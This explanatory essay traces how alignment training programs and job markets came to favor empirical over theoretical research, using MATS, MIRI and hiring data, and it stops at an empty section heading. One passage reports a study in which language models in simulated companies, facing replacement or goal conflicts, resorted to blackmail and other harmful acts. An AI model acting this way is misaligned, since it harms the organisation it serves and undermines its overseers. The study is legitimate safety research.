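# How training programs and hiring markets favored empirical over theoretical alignment skills

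## Two kinds of alignment research and the skills each asks for

AI alignment research is technical work on making artificial intelligence systems do what people intend. *AI safety technical research*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, calls a system misaligned if it aims at things people do not want, and defines the alignment problem as the search for a technical way to prevent this. Its main concern is future systems capable enough to make and carry out plans that would reduce humanity's influence over the world. Alignment is part of a wider field, technical AI safety, which also includes work such as making AI systems harder to misuse.

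Empirical alignment researchers train, test or inspect existing machine-learning models to learn how to make AI systems safe. Theoretical alignment researchers use proof, formal modeling and conceptual argument, often about systems that nobody has built yet. One branch of theoretical work, agent foundations, seeks mathematical accounts of agents, goals and reasoning. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was its main employer until 2024. Between 2019 and 2025, most newcomers to the field ran experiments, and a shrinking share worked on theory. This may be partly due to what each kind of work demands of a beginner.

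### One experiment and one theorem

Research fellows working with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studied whether a language model doing office work would act against the company using it. They built simulated companies in which a model could read sensitive information and send emails without human approval. In some scenarios the model faced replacement, and in others its goals conflicted with the company's. They tested 16 leading models, and models from several developers resorted to harmful behavior, including blackmail.

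Most of the work on a project like this is programming. A researcher writes a scenario, runs it many times, reads the output, changes one feature and runs it again. MATS, a mentored research fellowship in AI safety whose name originally stood for ML Alignment Theory Scholars, tells applicants to its Empirical track that they need solid Python, some comfort with the infrastructure for running models, and a sense of which experiments are worth running. It gives education and seniority less weight there than in its other tracks, and past fellows have ranged from undergraduates to senior industry researchers. A result is a measurement that other people can repeat, usually in a paper, a set of tests or open-source software. If all 16 models had behaved well, the fellows could still have published that finding.

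Abram Demski, who mentors agent foundations projects at MATS, works on a different kind of question: when should one learning process with limited computing power come to trust another? He aims to clarify when humans can justifiably trust AI systems. The same problem arises for an AI system that can rewrite itself. It would have to judge whether its successor will keep to its goals, and if the successor reasons better, the original cannot check every decision in advance.

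A theorist must first define trust. One candidate, familiar from the philosophy of probability, is deference. Process A trusts process B about a claim X if, on learning that B gives X probability p, A adopts p as its own probability. In symbols, P_A(X | P_B(X) = p) = p. This definition assumes that A can work out the consequences of whatever it learns, which a reasoner with limited time often can't do. So the theorist weakens the definition, or narrows the class of reasoners it covers, and then tries to prove that trust in the new sense has desirable consequences, such as A doing no worse by its own standards when it hands a decision to B. Much of the effort goes into finding the absurd results that a promising definition permits.

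In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair describes the daily work as reading math books, pacing around thinking hard, and trying to formulate and prove theorems. Demski tells applicants that their fit is roughly their philosophical skill times their mathematical skill. Someone very strong in one and weak in the other could still be an acceptable fellow, but a mathematician with no philosophy may not see which theorems are interesting, and a philosopher with almost no mathematics will struggle to produce or check a proof. Results in this kind of research are definitions, theorems, or proofs that something people hoped for is impossible. MATS expects many theory fellows to still be refining their results after the program ends.

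Altair finds it hard to think of an experiment that would help, because powerful agents do not exist yet and current models do not display the phenomenon in question. Altair thinks researchers need to understand the facts they already have, and compares this to Alan Turing's work on the theory of computation in 1936, which probably needed no experiments. A self-described outsider to the field disagrees in a long reply under the essay. The critic argues that humans and current AI models are both somewhat agent-like, so a theory of agency that does not apply to either gives little reason for confidence about future machines. The critic also thinks computation may be a rare case of an intuitive idea that formalizes neatly, and that people remember the elegant mathematics that later proved useful and forget the much larger amount that never did. Another commenter cites information theory and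 Einstein's thought experiments in reply, and points out that most experiments produce nothing useful either. The critic responds that such theories succeeded only after experiments had corrected their early versions.

Altair says the closest thing to an outside check is searching the literature and discussing ideas with other researchers. This affects training because beginners can often discover a flawed experiment from the data, but are more likely to need someone experienced to point out a flawed definition.

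### Mathematics on both sides

Some of the most mathematical work in the field is about real neural networks. MATS organizes its fellows into streams, each led by one or more mentors with a research agenda. In one stream, mentors from the research group Simplex study models trained to predict the next piece of a text. Predicting well requires keeping an updated estimate of the hidden state that the text so far suggests, and the mentors have found that these estimates form a geometric pattern in the network's internal activity. Another stream uses statistical physics to build simplified models of deep learning, and MATS lists it under both Theory and Empirical.

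The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, also does theoretical work on networks. The usual way to estimate how often a network will produce some disastrous output is to run it on many random inputs and count, but a sample of a million will probably miss an event that happens once in a billion runs. ARC's researchers want to estimate such quantities by reasoning from the network's structure. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), Arb Research's annual survey of the field, describes their current target as predictions that are certifiably at least as accurate as sampling. For one stream of this type, MATS looks for applicants with mathematical maturity and the background of a strong undergraduate in math, physics or computer science.

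Other theoretical work needs hardly any mathematics. Fellows in a MATS stream on AI welfare study what makes a being matter morally and how to tell whether an AI system does. A stream on how agents model, threaten and merge with one another has no required qualifications, only a preference for curious people who think clearly.

Empirical researchers settle questions by running systems, while theoretical researchers use argument and proof. The difference is a matter of degree, and 80,000 Hours describes it as a spectrum. Mathematically trained researchers are not necessarily theorists. A mathematician who joins a team doing interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, may spend most days on experiments, so a field can gain mathematicians while losing theorists.

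### From a first course to a first job

The route into empirical work is fairly well defined. It starts with an introductory course, such as the AI Alignment Course that 80,000 Hours recommends. Next is a skills course, often ARENA (the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator), which teaches the engineering needed for experiments. Then comes a mentored fellowship, followed by a job at an AI company, a nonprofit or a government institute, or a grant for independent work. Some people do a PhD instead, especially if they want to lead research, and some skip steps. Employers have also published rough tests of readiness. Google DeepMind's safety team said it would probably want to interview an engineer who shared its interests and could reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours.

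The same guide, parts of which date from 2023, has less advice on theory. It says that there are fewer jobs and that concrete advice is harder to give. It suggests reading about a topic for 10 to 100 hours, then spending about as long trying to come up with new ideas. Its test of fit is whether the reader could have got into a top-ten PhD program in math or theoretical computer science. ARC was open to people with no research background, though it looked for creativity, broad mathematical knowledge, experience with proofs or algorithms, and extended thinking about alignment.

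Some mentors require more, including Vanessa Kosoy. MATS's *Agent Foundations* describes her learning-theoretic agenda as an attempt to formalize intelligence and value alignment mathematically. *Gauging interest for a learning theoretic agenda mentorship*, a call for people to work on it, requires experience proving non-trivial original theorems, which no ten-week course could supply. It says the typical applicant is expected to be a PhD student or postdoc.

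Many newcomers first do alignment research under supervision in a fellowship, and MATS is the best-documented example. Its latest program ran for ten weeks in Berkeley and London, ending on December 4, according to MATS's *Autumn 2026*. Promising fellows can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and roughly 80 percent of applicants in recent cohorts got one. MATS's *Summer 2026* describes the summer program as its largest to date, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors planned. MATS says 75 percent of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security, but this figure does not separate theorists from experimenters.

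A mentor is a researcher who guides a fellow's project from the choice of question to the final write-up. At MATS, mentors meet with fellows for at least an hour a week and exchange messages with them in between. Some mentors assign the project. In the stream that Anthropic's researchers run, mentors pitch ideas at the start, fellows try some out for about a week, and whoever pitched the chosen idea becomes the primary mentor. Demski discusses current research with each fellow and aims to settle on a topic by the second week. Mentors then help with obstacles, comment on results and suggest what to try next. MATS also employs research managers, who meet most fellows weekly and help with planning and grant applications, but they do not replace mentors. People apply to streams, and every stream needs a mentor to lead it, so a subject without mentors has no places even if many people want to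 study it.

### How far theory's share fell

The most detailed public headcounts of the field come from Stephen McAleese. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) put technical AI safety research at about 300 full-time equivalents (FTEs, each the work of one full-time person), and *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) put it at about 600. For the later count, McAleese listed 70 organizations, looked at team pages, LinkedIn and publications, and guessed intuitively how many people at each worked on safety. He listed MIRI under agent foundations with 10 FTEs and a closing date of 2024, the year it gave up technical research for advocacy.

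The table gives founding and closing years, so readers can count the agent foundations groups active at earlier dates and compare that number with the total.

| Year | Agent foundations FTEs | All technical FTEs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 12 | 110 | 11% |
| 2020 | 12 | 154 | 8% |
| 2023 | 18 | 522 | 3.4% |
| 2025 | 8 | 604 | 1.3% |

By 2023, with MIRI still open, agent foundations' share of the field had already fallen by about two thirds, even though more people worked in it. If MIRI's ten had stayed, the 2025 share would still have been only about 3 percent. On these numbers, the share fell mainly because agent foundations barely grew while the rest of the field multiplied. The eight FTEs left in 2025 worked at Dovetail (five), CORAL (two) and Orthogonal (one).

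The figures are rough. McAleese used each organization's latest size for every year since its founding, so Google DeepMind counts as 30 safety researchers from 2010 onward, and McAleese agreed with a reader who thought the early totals were too high. If 10 is about right for MIRI in those years, agent foundations had more than 11 percent of the field in 2017 and the real fall was steeper. The doubling from 300 to 600 is also uncertain. The 2022 estimate included about 80 people outside the listed organizations, such as independent researchers, and adding up the 2025 table the same way gives 386 for 2022. Two versions of the 2025 post have different totals, 604 and 620, but agent foundations is 1.3 percent of either.

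A more serious problem is that each organization gets a single category. The table puts all 40 of Anthropic's FTEs under interpretability, along with Simplex, and any theorists at Google DeepMind in a miscellaneous group. ARC's four FTEs have their own category, and adding them brings the 2025 share to 2 percent. Arb Research, which sorted the field by research agenda, gave rough staffing ranges for eight theoretical agendas that add up to between 14 and 73 FTEs. That total probably counts some people twice, and it lacks a figure for the general agent foundations entry. Theory may therefore be several times larger than the table suggests, but it is still small compared with the more than 500 people Arb Research loosely credits to a single empirical approach, adjusting models' behavior through further training.

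These numbers have several possible explanations. Perhaps a shortage of mentors held theory back, because capable people who wanted to do it found nobody to supervise them. In that case, programs should have turned away qualified theory applicants, and theory should have grown wherever someone supplied supervision. Or theory may have lost jobs, money or credibility first, which left few working theorists to act as mentors. Extra mentors would then have produced few extra theorists. It is also possible that something else, such as the arrival of language models that almost anyone could experiment on, drew newcomers and potential mentors away from theory together. If so, established theorists should have moved to experiments at about the same time as newcomers did.

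## What AI labs, nonprofits and funders wanted from new researchers

One reason to learn experimental work was that employers kept asking for it. Safety teams were openly recruiting engineers by 2018, six years before MIRI stopped its technical research. Evidence of this demand also includes counts of job postings from 2023 onward and, from 2024 onward, interviews with people who hire.

### Engineers wanted, 2018 to 2022

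Catherine Olsson, a research engineer at Google Brain, wrote *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (80,000 Hours, November 2018) for programmers who wanted to work on safety. Olsson wrote that abstract mathematics was not the best approach to every safety problem. Researchers could tackle some with coding experiments and prototypes, so some teams wanted more software and machine-learning engineers. A candidate needed a technical degree or similar experience, enough programming skill to pass a Google interview, an interest in safety and, usually, willingness to move to London or the San Francisco Bay Area.

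Some of these jobs required no machine learning experience. For the others, Olsson thought a good programmer would need at least 200 hours of practice implementing and debugging known algorithms. Candidates did not have to do original research first, and Olsson thought practicing on well-established algorithms was probably better than practicing on safety problems.

Olsson's example was Daniel Ziegler, who at the start of 2018 was a strong programmer with only basic knowledge of machine learning. Ziegler asked Dario Amodei, who led OpenAI's safety team at the time, what to study. Ziegler and a housemate then spent about six weeks on deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and reward. They read 20 to 30 papers and rebuilt a handful of the main algorithms, spending 2 to 10 days on each. OpenAI's safety team hired Ziegler as an engineer afterward. On its podcast,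 80,000 Hours compared those six weeks with the six years that Ziegler's PhD might have taken.

The guide lists openings at OpenAI, DeepMind, Google, the nonprofit Ought and a Berkeley research center, and even MIRI was looking for software engineers. Olsson was writing for engineers, so readers can't tell from the list how many theorists these employers wanted.

Andy Jones, an engineer at Anthropic, made a stronger claim three years later in *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers* (2021). Jones wrote that Anthropic would always like more researchers, but that a shortage of great engineers was limiting its safety work, and that several other safety organizations felt the same. Jones traced the need for engineers to GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Before then, safety researchers could only predict what might go wrong with advanced AI, but GPT-3 gave them a real, if weak,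 system to experiment on. The experiments ran on custom software with hundreds of thousands or even millions of lines of code, and few people in the field had learned to manage projects that large. Even a prototype now took serious engineering, so Anthropic drew no firm line between engineers and researchers. Jones added that the field should never consist only of experiments.

Jones suggested that readers ask themselves whether they could, with a few weeks' work, add a feature to a major machine-learning library or fix a serious bug in one. Jones wrote in an advertisement sent to a mailing list for women in machine learning that all of Anthropic's research was essentially this kind of work.

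Jones's essay swayed at least one newcomer, a software engineer who commented that they were leaning toward engineering. An older document had described a shortage of both research scientists and research engineers, the commenter wrote, but engineers now seemed scarcer and the engineering route looked easier to enter. Other readers were frustrated. Employers were short of very good engineers, but plenty of people wanted to become one. Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, had just received about 500 applications for 30 places on a machine-learning training course and had turned away many people it considered promising.

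Others repeated and broadened the message. In February 2022, 80,000 Hours wrote in a note added to Olsson's guide that the need for engineers seemed even greater than in 2018, and that they could start with less knowledge of AI safety than the guide implied. Ought's *AI Safety Needs Great Product Builders* (2022) extended Jones's appeal to designers, product managers and founders. Cold Takes' *Jobs that can help with the most important century* grouped AI safety research and engineering together as work that required technical ability but not necessarily a background in AI. Some of these writers were recruiting for their own employers, so their appeals are good evidence of what those employers wanted but much weaker evidence that engineering was the most useful work for a newcomer.

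### Job postings and pay

The job market grew quickly after that. 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings*, from early 2025, reports that the organization advertised an average of 63 AI-related jobs a month in 2023 and 105 in 2024, though some of the growth may have come from staff getting better at finding jobs to list. Staff tagged research more often than any other skill. Most postings were for people with one to nine years of experience, and few were for complete beginners.

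Weronika Zurek's *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026) gives a more detailed count of postings on the same board over the three years to March 2026. Each posting has one or more skill tags. Research is tagged on 43 percent of postings, policy on 24 percent, software engineering on 21 percent and information security on 19 percent. No tag separates theory from experiment, and "research" can also mean legal or policy research. The closest indication available is how often employers wanted research and software engineering skills in the same person. The last column of the table is calculated by dividing Zurek's counts.

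| Employer | Postings | Tagged research | Share of research postings also tagged software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | 645 | 239 | 46% |
| Public institutions | 386 | 186 | 32% |
| Nonprofits | 440 | 205 | 21% |
| Academia | 229 | 196 | 12% |

At AI companies, almost half of the research jobs also called for software engineering. The UK AI Security Institute accounted for 45 of the 60 public-sector jobs that combined research and software engineering. Many of the remaining research jobs were in policy or security, so they were not necessarily open to theorists. Zurek warns that organizations fill many positions privately or advertise them elsewhere, and expects senior jobs to be the most underrepresented.

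Machine-learning engineers also had a much larger market outside safety. A commenter on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that the number of people working to make AI more capable was growing by 30 to 40 percent a year, compared with McAleese's figure of 21 percent for technical safety. Safety teams may have found engineers scarce partly because they were competing with the rest of the industry. The larger market also made engineering a less risky skill to learn. Olsson advised anyone who could not get a safety job to find one elsewhere that built relevant experience and switch later, but expected research engineering jobs outside safety to be more competitive than those on safety teams.

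Theorists who did find work could be well paid. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered researchers between $150,000 and $400,000 a year, depending on experience. The two job-board analyses do not cover salaries, so they cannot show whether engineers typically earned more. The shortage of posts was a more obvious problem. ARC announced another hiring round in *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers*, paused it in January 2024 and expected to reopen it in the second half of the year. ARC had only about four full-time staff in 2025, and one pause in its hiring could remove a large part of a theorist's options.

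### What 31 interviewees told MATS

In the winter and spring of 2024, MATS staff interviewed 31 people, including senior researchers, leaders of organizations, funders and policy experts, to learn whom MATS should train. The interviews were anonymous and lasted between 30 minutes and two hours each. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), by yams (a username), Carson Jones and colleagues, uses these interviews to describe demand in terms of three types of researcher. It merges the answers into a collective view without counting them, so a reader cannot tell how many interviewees held each opinion.

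Iterators run experiments quickly and learn from the results. Ethan Perez is the study's central example, and Neel Nanda is another. Connectors come up with ideas that link theory to experiment, as Paul Christiano and Buck Shlegeris have done. Amplifiers know enough to do research themselves but are most useful as managers or communicators who make other researchers more productive. The types are loose, and experienced people often fit more than one.

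Most Connectors can design and run experiments, and they use theory to decide which ones are worth doing. A mathematician who only proves theorems would be an unusual Connector, so low demand for Connectors is only indirect evidence of low demand for pure theorists.

The study ranks needs separately for each kind of employer. Scaling labs are the companies that train the largest AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

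| Where the researcher would work | First priority | Second priority |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at scaling labs | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical organizations with fewer than 10 FTEs | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers |
| Technical organizations with 10 to 30 FTEs | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

Scaling labs had a large backlog of experiments, and questions that nobody had yet turned into experiments. An experienced Iterator could work through both without formalizing every intermediate result. Nearly all lab roles also required excellent programming, because many developers would be lost in a codebase as large as Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

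Small organizations had a different reason. Most had formed around the vision of one Connector, who needed people to help carry it out, and a second Connector would bring their own vision. These groups were usually short of money, and their founders could handle the management themselves. Organizations approaching about 20 people began to need someone to manage staff and projects. Several interviewees hiring for such roles had found that people with a strong research vision tended to be worse at compromise. They chose candidates who worked well with others, since the existing leaders could supply the vision.

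Academics also wanted Iterators most, but they valued Connectors more than the labs or small organizations did. They particularly liked research that related current language models to older ideas in AI, while scaling labs and most small safety organizations mainly studied the current models themselves.

Funders of independent research said they already had plenty of talented applicants. They wanted more proposals on a few established directions, such as topics Open Philanthropy had requested or the agendas of MATS mentors, and were less keen on a large number of speculative new agendas. From this, yams and colleagues inferred that funders would prefer independent researchers to work like Iterators.

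The clearest statement about theory is in a footnote. According to the footnote, there are "few opportunities for those pursuing non-prosaic, theoretical AI safety research" because the job and funding market focuses mainly on prosaic alignment. Prosaic alignment is research that assumes developers will build advanced AI with roughly today's machine-learning methods.

Iterators were also easier to train than Connectors. A program could turn a technically able person into a useful Iterator fairly quickly by providing a problem and some support, although someone from outside the field might need six months or more of preparation. Connectors improved by reading widely and arguing about their ideas with a range of specialists, who had little time for this, and a Connector might produce almost nothing for a long while. One interviewee, asked whether another person with big ideas would help, said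 the ideas would have to be really good, because many people's ideas were not. Most organizations would still have made an exception for an experienced researcher with a record of influential ideas.

MATS and similar programs were receiving many applications from aspiring Connectors. The MATS team concluded that the field might be attracting too many inexperienced Connectors for the jobs and funding available. It decided to favor Iterators, who were easier to identify (partly through coding tests), train and place in jobs. It also decided not to select against Amplifiers and, for Connectors, to treat the program as more of a residency than a bootcamp. Employers' preferences thus influenced who got trained as well as who got hired. MATS expected that some Iterators would grow into Connector roles with experience.

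### Did the interviews measure the right thing?

In a comment on the EA Forum copy of the study, a member of Anthropic's interpretability team disputed the ranking for scaling labs. The team considered managers its most important hire and expected a shortage of them to limit its growth. The commenter also thought the study gave too little weight to research engineers, saying one of the team's recent papers would have been impossible without them. yams replied that each manager makes room for 5 to 10 more Iterators. A lab setting up a new safety team might need one or two Amplifiers and 5 to 10 Iterators, so managers could be the most urgent hire while Iterators remained the most numerous. The reply also counted research engineers as a kind of Iterator. This is a reasonable answer if the purpose is to decide how many of each type to train, though neither position makes theorists a higher priority.

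Another reader thought the main limitation was that MATS had asked existing organizations. The reader wrote that asking them how many Connectors they needed was a bit like asking a company how many CEOs it wanted. A company wants one CEO, however valuable CEOs are, and has no vacancy for someone who would do better to start a rival. The MATS team replied that it had deliberately said little about the people needed to found new organizations, since that depended on wider questions of strategy. This reply largely concedes the limitation. The interviews could show that existing organizations had few openings for people with new agendas, but not how many new organizations the field could use.

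A third reader argued that if 100 people already work on interpretability, they have probably made most of the easy discoveries, so another Iterator may add little. According to yams, many interviewees wanted something like 50 new Iterators, 10 Amplifiers to manage them, and only one or two Connectors. The interviewees were working on different agendas, and yams thought each agenda could absorb more than 100 Iterators with enough managers and money. But yams wanted a mix, and expected five Iterators with one Amplifier and one Connector to achieve more than 30 Iterators alone.

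Around late 2025, Jacob Haimes, host of the podcast Into AI Safety, raised a related worry with Ryan Kidd, MATS's co-executive director. A friend of Haimes had said that the field was training paralegals when it also needed lawyers. Kidd answered that an Iterator does far more than carry out instructions, and compared the job to Kidd's own PhD work in quantum physics, which involved forming and testing new hypotheses within established theories. Kidd also said that the people running labs, including those who were Connectors themselves, did not want more ideas because they already had too many and needed people to test them. Kidd acknowledged that this argument depends on the lab leaders being right about their own ideas. Haimes said that one or two MATS alumni he had met were technically strong but weak at forming and testing hypotheses, and Kidd agreed that mentors differ in how well they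 teach this.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who favors theoretical work, challenged that assumption. The 2024 study first appeared on the forum LessWrong as *Talent needs in technical AI safety*, and Benson-Tilsen objected that this title confused what employers said they could use with what researchers would need to solve alignment. The original footnote also defined technical safety as research on current AI methods, although pure mathematics is obviously technical. Benson-Tilsen wanted newcomers to know that research on current methods is easier to make progress on, better funded and quicker to give feedback, but that it favors tractable problems and may never reach the hardest ones.

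One defense of these preferences is that people already in the field have the best available information about what would help. Benson-Tilsen replied that this depends on how well they know how to turn effort into progress. If most experts expect their own plans to fail, they may need newcomers who will try something else, and Benson-Tilsen thought most had expected this a couple of years earlier. Another commenter defended experiments, arguing that useful research often begins with a simple test and a surprising result. The commenter added that quick feedback from many small tests is valuable because nobody can say in advance which parts of a problem will be hardest.

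Kidd replied that the study made "a descriptive, not a normative, claim" about available jobs and funding. MATS had supported several theoretical agendas, including Kosoy's, and would welcome experienced agent foundations mentors, because that area seemed especially short of them. Kidd rewrote the footnote to acknowledge the lack of theoretical openings, and MATS later changed the study's title to refer to the needs of safety teams. In the same exchange, Kidd said that talented newcomers to theory had few mentors, few jobs and little funding, so his account fits a shortage of jobs as well as it fits a shortage of mentors.

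They also disagreed about what funders should do. Benson-Tilsen wanted them to pay promising young people to spend perhaps three years on the central problems, with little evaluation along the way. Kidd thought this sounded like a more exploratory PhD and offered to consider funding some. Benson-Tilsen doubted that many supervisors would allow enough freedom. Even with far more money to give away, Kidd was not sure that stipends would help people who lacked good mentors and a way to tell whether they were making progress.

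Demand from existing employers does not measure which research the field most needs, and MATS did not claim that it did. The interviews were also biased toward work that was already common. McAleese counted only about a dozen FTEs at agent foundations groups and ARC combined in 2025. Leaders of a field with so few theorists will make few requests for more, whether or not more would be useful. But newcomers need salaries, and the study was probably an accurate guide to where the paid jobs were for someone choosing what to learn in 2024.

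### What employers expected from automation

For a follow-up by MATS, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025, most of them in technical safety and a smaller number in policy. Technical organizations still strongly preferred Iterators, and demand for Amplifiers was growing. But interviewees now put more emphasis on a shortage of senior people. Each senior researcher could supervise only a few juniors well, so organizations with money to hire often could not take on anyone who needed much guidance. They looked for people who could work independently from the start, and gave more weight to a reference from a colleague they knew than to a publication or an interview. A few larger organizations had enough supervisors but could not get internal approval for more staff.

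This shortage of senior supervisors also affected experimental work, which grew anyway. The shortage could explain theory's falling share only if it was worse in theory or harder to work around there.

Interviewees also said AI was changing the work. Some teams at leading AI companies said their processes had completely changed in three years, and they were moving toward AI agents that could build whole software features unaided. Senior engineers got much more out of these tools than juniors did because they could recognize and correct badly designed code, while juniors often accepted code that someone later had to rewrite. Organizations expected to need fewer junior people for technical tasks within two to five years, and to value research taste more, meaning the ability to choose promising questions and drop poor ones.

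If AI does more of the routine experimental work, deciding what to test becomes a larger part of a researcher's job. Most of the technical organizations Teichman interviewed expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years. In 2024, interviewees had not agreed on how needs would change. The comparison is not exact, because Teichman's definition of Connectors, people who create entirely new research paradigms, is more demanding than the earlier one. Teichman also suggested that training people who can set research agendas might do more good than training more people to work on existing ones.

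A reader asked how well the 2024 findings had held up. MATS had not checked formally, but Teichman's impression was that the three types still made sense and that the emphasis was shifting. Labs still wanted Iterators, though they admitted that AI would largely replace those skills in a few years. They were starting to look for people who were part Connector and part Iterator, or at least Iterators with exceptional research taste.

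The available evidence from 2026 fits parts of this forecast. *AIS Hiring Snapshot*, which draws on organizations' own hiring systems, covers 69 safety roles. Only 11 list a minimum amount of experience, but the median minimum among those is four years, and hardly any have a minimum of two years or less. Anthropic's public job board has a similarly small share of early-career openings. A shortage of supervisors or early automation of junior work could explain this pattern. But 80,000 Hours was already finding few entry-level jobs in 2023 and 2024, so automation is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

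Demand for Amplifiers is easier to see. In spring 2026 Kairos and Constellation, two organizations that develop people for AI safety careers, said that one of the field's largest gaps was capable generalists, such as program managers, chiefs of staff and founders. They argued that ambitious young people became researchers even when it did not suit them, because research had the clearest career path. They announced a residency to train generalists. Zurek's data are consistent with such a gap. Of 349 leadership postings, 52 percent carried the management tag and under 9 percent the research tag. However, a commenter on *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* complained that safety organizations could not define their needs, and so wrote poor job requirements and screened candidates badly.

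There is no comparable sign of rising demand for Connectors. Job advertisements do not use the term, and organizations may privately approach the people they want to set their research agendas. Even if the forecast is right, pure theorists may not benefit much, since the person the labs described to Teichman would still run experiments.

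## How alignment theorists were trained, and why those programs ended or stayed small

Employers who wanted experimenters could recruit from the rest of the technology industry. Agent foundations had no comparable industry to recruit from, so MIRI, the field's main employer, trained many newcomers itself. It started a summer program in 2015 and by 2018 was also holding short workshops for programmers.

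### MIRI's summer program and workshops

The MIRI Summer Fellows Program began in July 2015 as a three-week course. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches reasoning techniques, ran it for MIRI and planned to go ahead only if it found at least 14 good participants. Applicants had an interview, and participants paid no fees. By the fifth program, in August 2019, the course lasted about two weeks. MIRI (2019) described it as a retreat for mathematicians and programmers with a serious interest in making technical progress on alignment. Participants learned some of CFAR's techniques, got a broad introduction to MIRI's view of the problem, and spent several days working on open questions with MIRI staff.

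Interest in the program rose quickly. In its review of 2018, MIRI reported 50 applications for 20 places in 2017 and more than 170 for 30 places in 2018, and it called the 2018 applicants extremely strong. That year's program was more mathematical than the one before, and at the end fellows published a burst of pieces on topics such as the problems with utility functions (numerical scores for how much an agent wants each outcome). MIRI thought the fellows had gone deeper into alignment problems than earlier groups and had started more lasting collaborations. The program had plenty of interested applicants in 2018, though nobody knows how many of the roughly 140 it turned away could have become good theorists.

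MIRI and CFAR also ran the AI Risk for Computer Scientists workshops, which were free and lasted about five days. They held eight in 2018 and eight in 2019. colm, who handled applications to the summer program, told one applicant that the workshops focused more on computer science and the summer program more on mathematics. MIRI also aimed the summer program at people interested in embedded agency, the problem of how an agent should reason about a world that it is part of.

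MIRI's workshops for programmers supplied more of its staff than its summer program for mathematicians did, although the summer program gave participants more time with MIRI's researchers. Of the people who attended a workshop in 2018, one joined MIRI full-time, four became interns there, and about ten had good prospects of joining within a year. Several others went to other safety organizations. MIRI's review of that year has no similar count for the summer fellows, but MIRI (2019) wrote in a fundraising appeal that its new hires and trial employees typically came from the workshops.

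Interns got longer supervision. MIRI hosted nine in 2018 for about two and a half months each, at a total cost of around $170,000. It paid them more than it had paid earlier interns, partly to attract engineers with other good offers. Some interns worked on theory. Alex Appel wrote about decision theory and by 2020 was working with Vanessa Kosoy on infra-Bayesianism, a framework for agents whose hypotheses may all be wrong. Evan Hubinger co-wrote a paper on AI systems that develop goals of their own during training, and joined MIRI's staff in 2019. A year later Hubinger was mentoring two newcomers, Mark Xu and Adam Shimi. Shimi later started a training program for theorists.

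People elsewhere could join a MIRIx group, a local group that studied MIRI's research. These groups took little of MIRI staff's time, but their members could easily end up reading papers without doing any mathematics. Scott Garrabrant, who led MIRI's agent foundations research, suggested they work through a set of exercises he published in November 2018. MIRI also published a guide in 2019 for independent researchers and new research groups.

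### A problem from Garrabrant's exercises

The exercises are about fixed points. A fixed point of a function f is an input x that f leaves unchanged, so f(x) = x. Fixed points come up in agent foundations because agents have to reason about themselves and about others who are reasoning about them. Suppose a forecaster announces that a bank has probability x of failing. Depositors react to the announcement, and the true probability becomes f(x). The forecast is correct only if x is a fixed point of f.

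An early exercise asks for a proof that a correct forecast, meaning a number x where f(x) = x, always exists if the function f is continuous and turns numbers from 0 to 1 into numbers from 0 to 1. Continuous means roughly that the output never jumps as x changes. The difference f(x) − x can't be negative at x = 0 or positive at x = 1, and it also changes without jumping, so it must equal zero for some x from 0 to 1.

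In a later exercise, students consider how little they learn from this proof. They have to find a family of functions f_t, for t from 0 to 1, that changes continuously with t but has no continuous way to pick one fixed point for each t. In the bank example, t could be how nervous the depositors are.

A student might first try functions with two fixed points, which require a rule to select one, but the rule can often follow that point as t changes. The student needs a family that forces every rule to jump, for example by having a single fixed point that is at one end for low values of t and at the other end for high values. One such family is f_t(x) = x + t − 1/2, with results below 0 replaced by 0 and results above 1 replaced by 1.

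When t is less than 1/2, the function lowers every number except 0, so 0 is the only fixed point. When t is greater than 1/2, the function raises every number except 1, so 1 is the only fixed point. When t is 1/2, it changes nothing, so every number is a fixed point. A small change in t never changes an output by more than the change in t, so the family is continuous. But any rule for choosing a fixed point must give 0 for every t below 1/2 and 1 for every t above it, so it jumps at 1/2 whatever value it gives there. For the forecaster, a tiny increase in nervousness can change the only correct forecast from certain survival to certain failure.

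MIRI's researchers met the same difficulty in their own work. According to *Fixed Point Discussion*, Garrabrant's commentary on the exercises, they used theorems of this kind to construct reflective oracles and logical inductors. Reflective oracles let idealized agents reason about agents as powerful as themselves, and logical inductors assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved yet. The theorems guarantee at least one solution, but there may be many, with no principled way to choose among them. A theorist who defines rational belief in this way has to decide whether to accept that or change the definition.

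This exercise requires students to show that no possible rule works, including rules nobody has thought of. A program could show that particular rules jump, but it could not test them all, so students can't check their answer by running code as they would in a typical coding exercise. They have to find an argument that covers every rule and then look for holes in it themselves. Readers who posted solutions to Garrabrant's exercises missed some holes in their own arguments. One proof relied on a function's gradient, and another reader asked whether a function that is only continuous needs to have one. Someone else conceded that an objection broke their proof and did not know how to fix it.

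The exercises require little mathematics beyond first courses in subjects like logic and topology. Garrabrant had found introductory courses in every branch of mathematics helpful for agent foundations, and later courses much less helpful. Participants in the summer program tested the problems and found errors. Garrabrant presented the exercises as preparation, with no direct connection to AI safety. They give practice in building and criticizing proofs, but a beginner who finishes them still has to learn which questions about AI are worth turning into mathematics.

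### MIRI recruits engineers, 2017 to 2020

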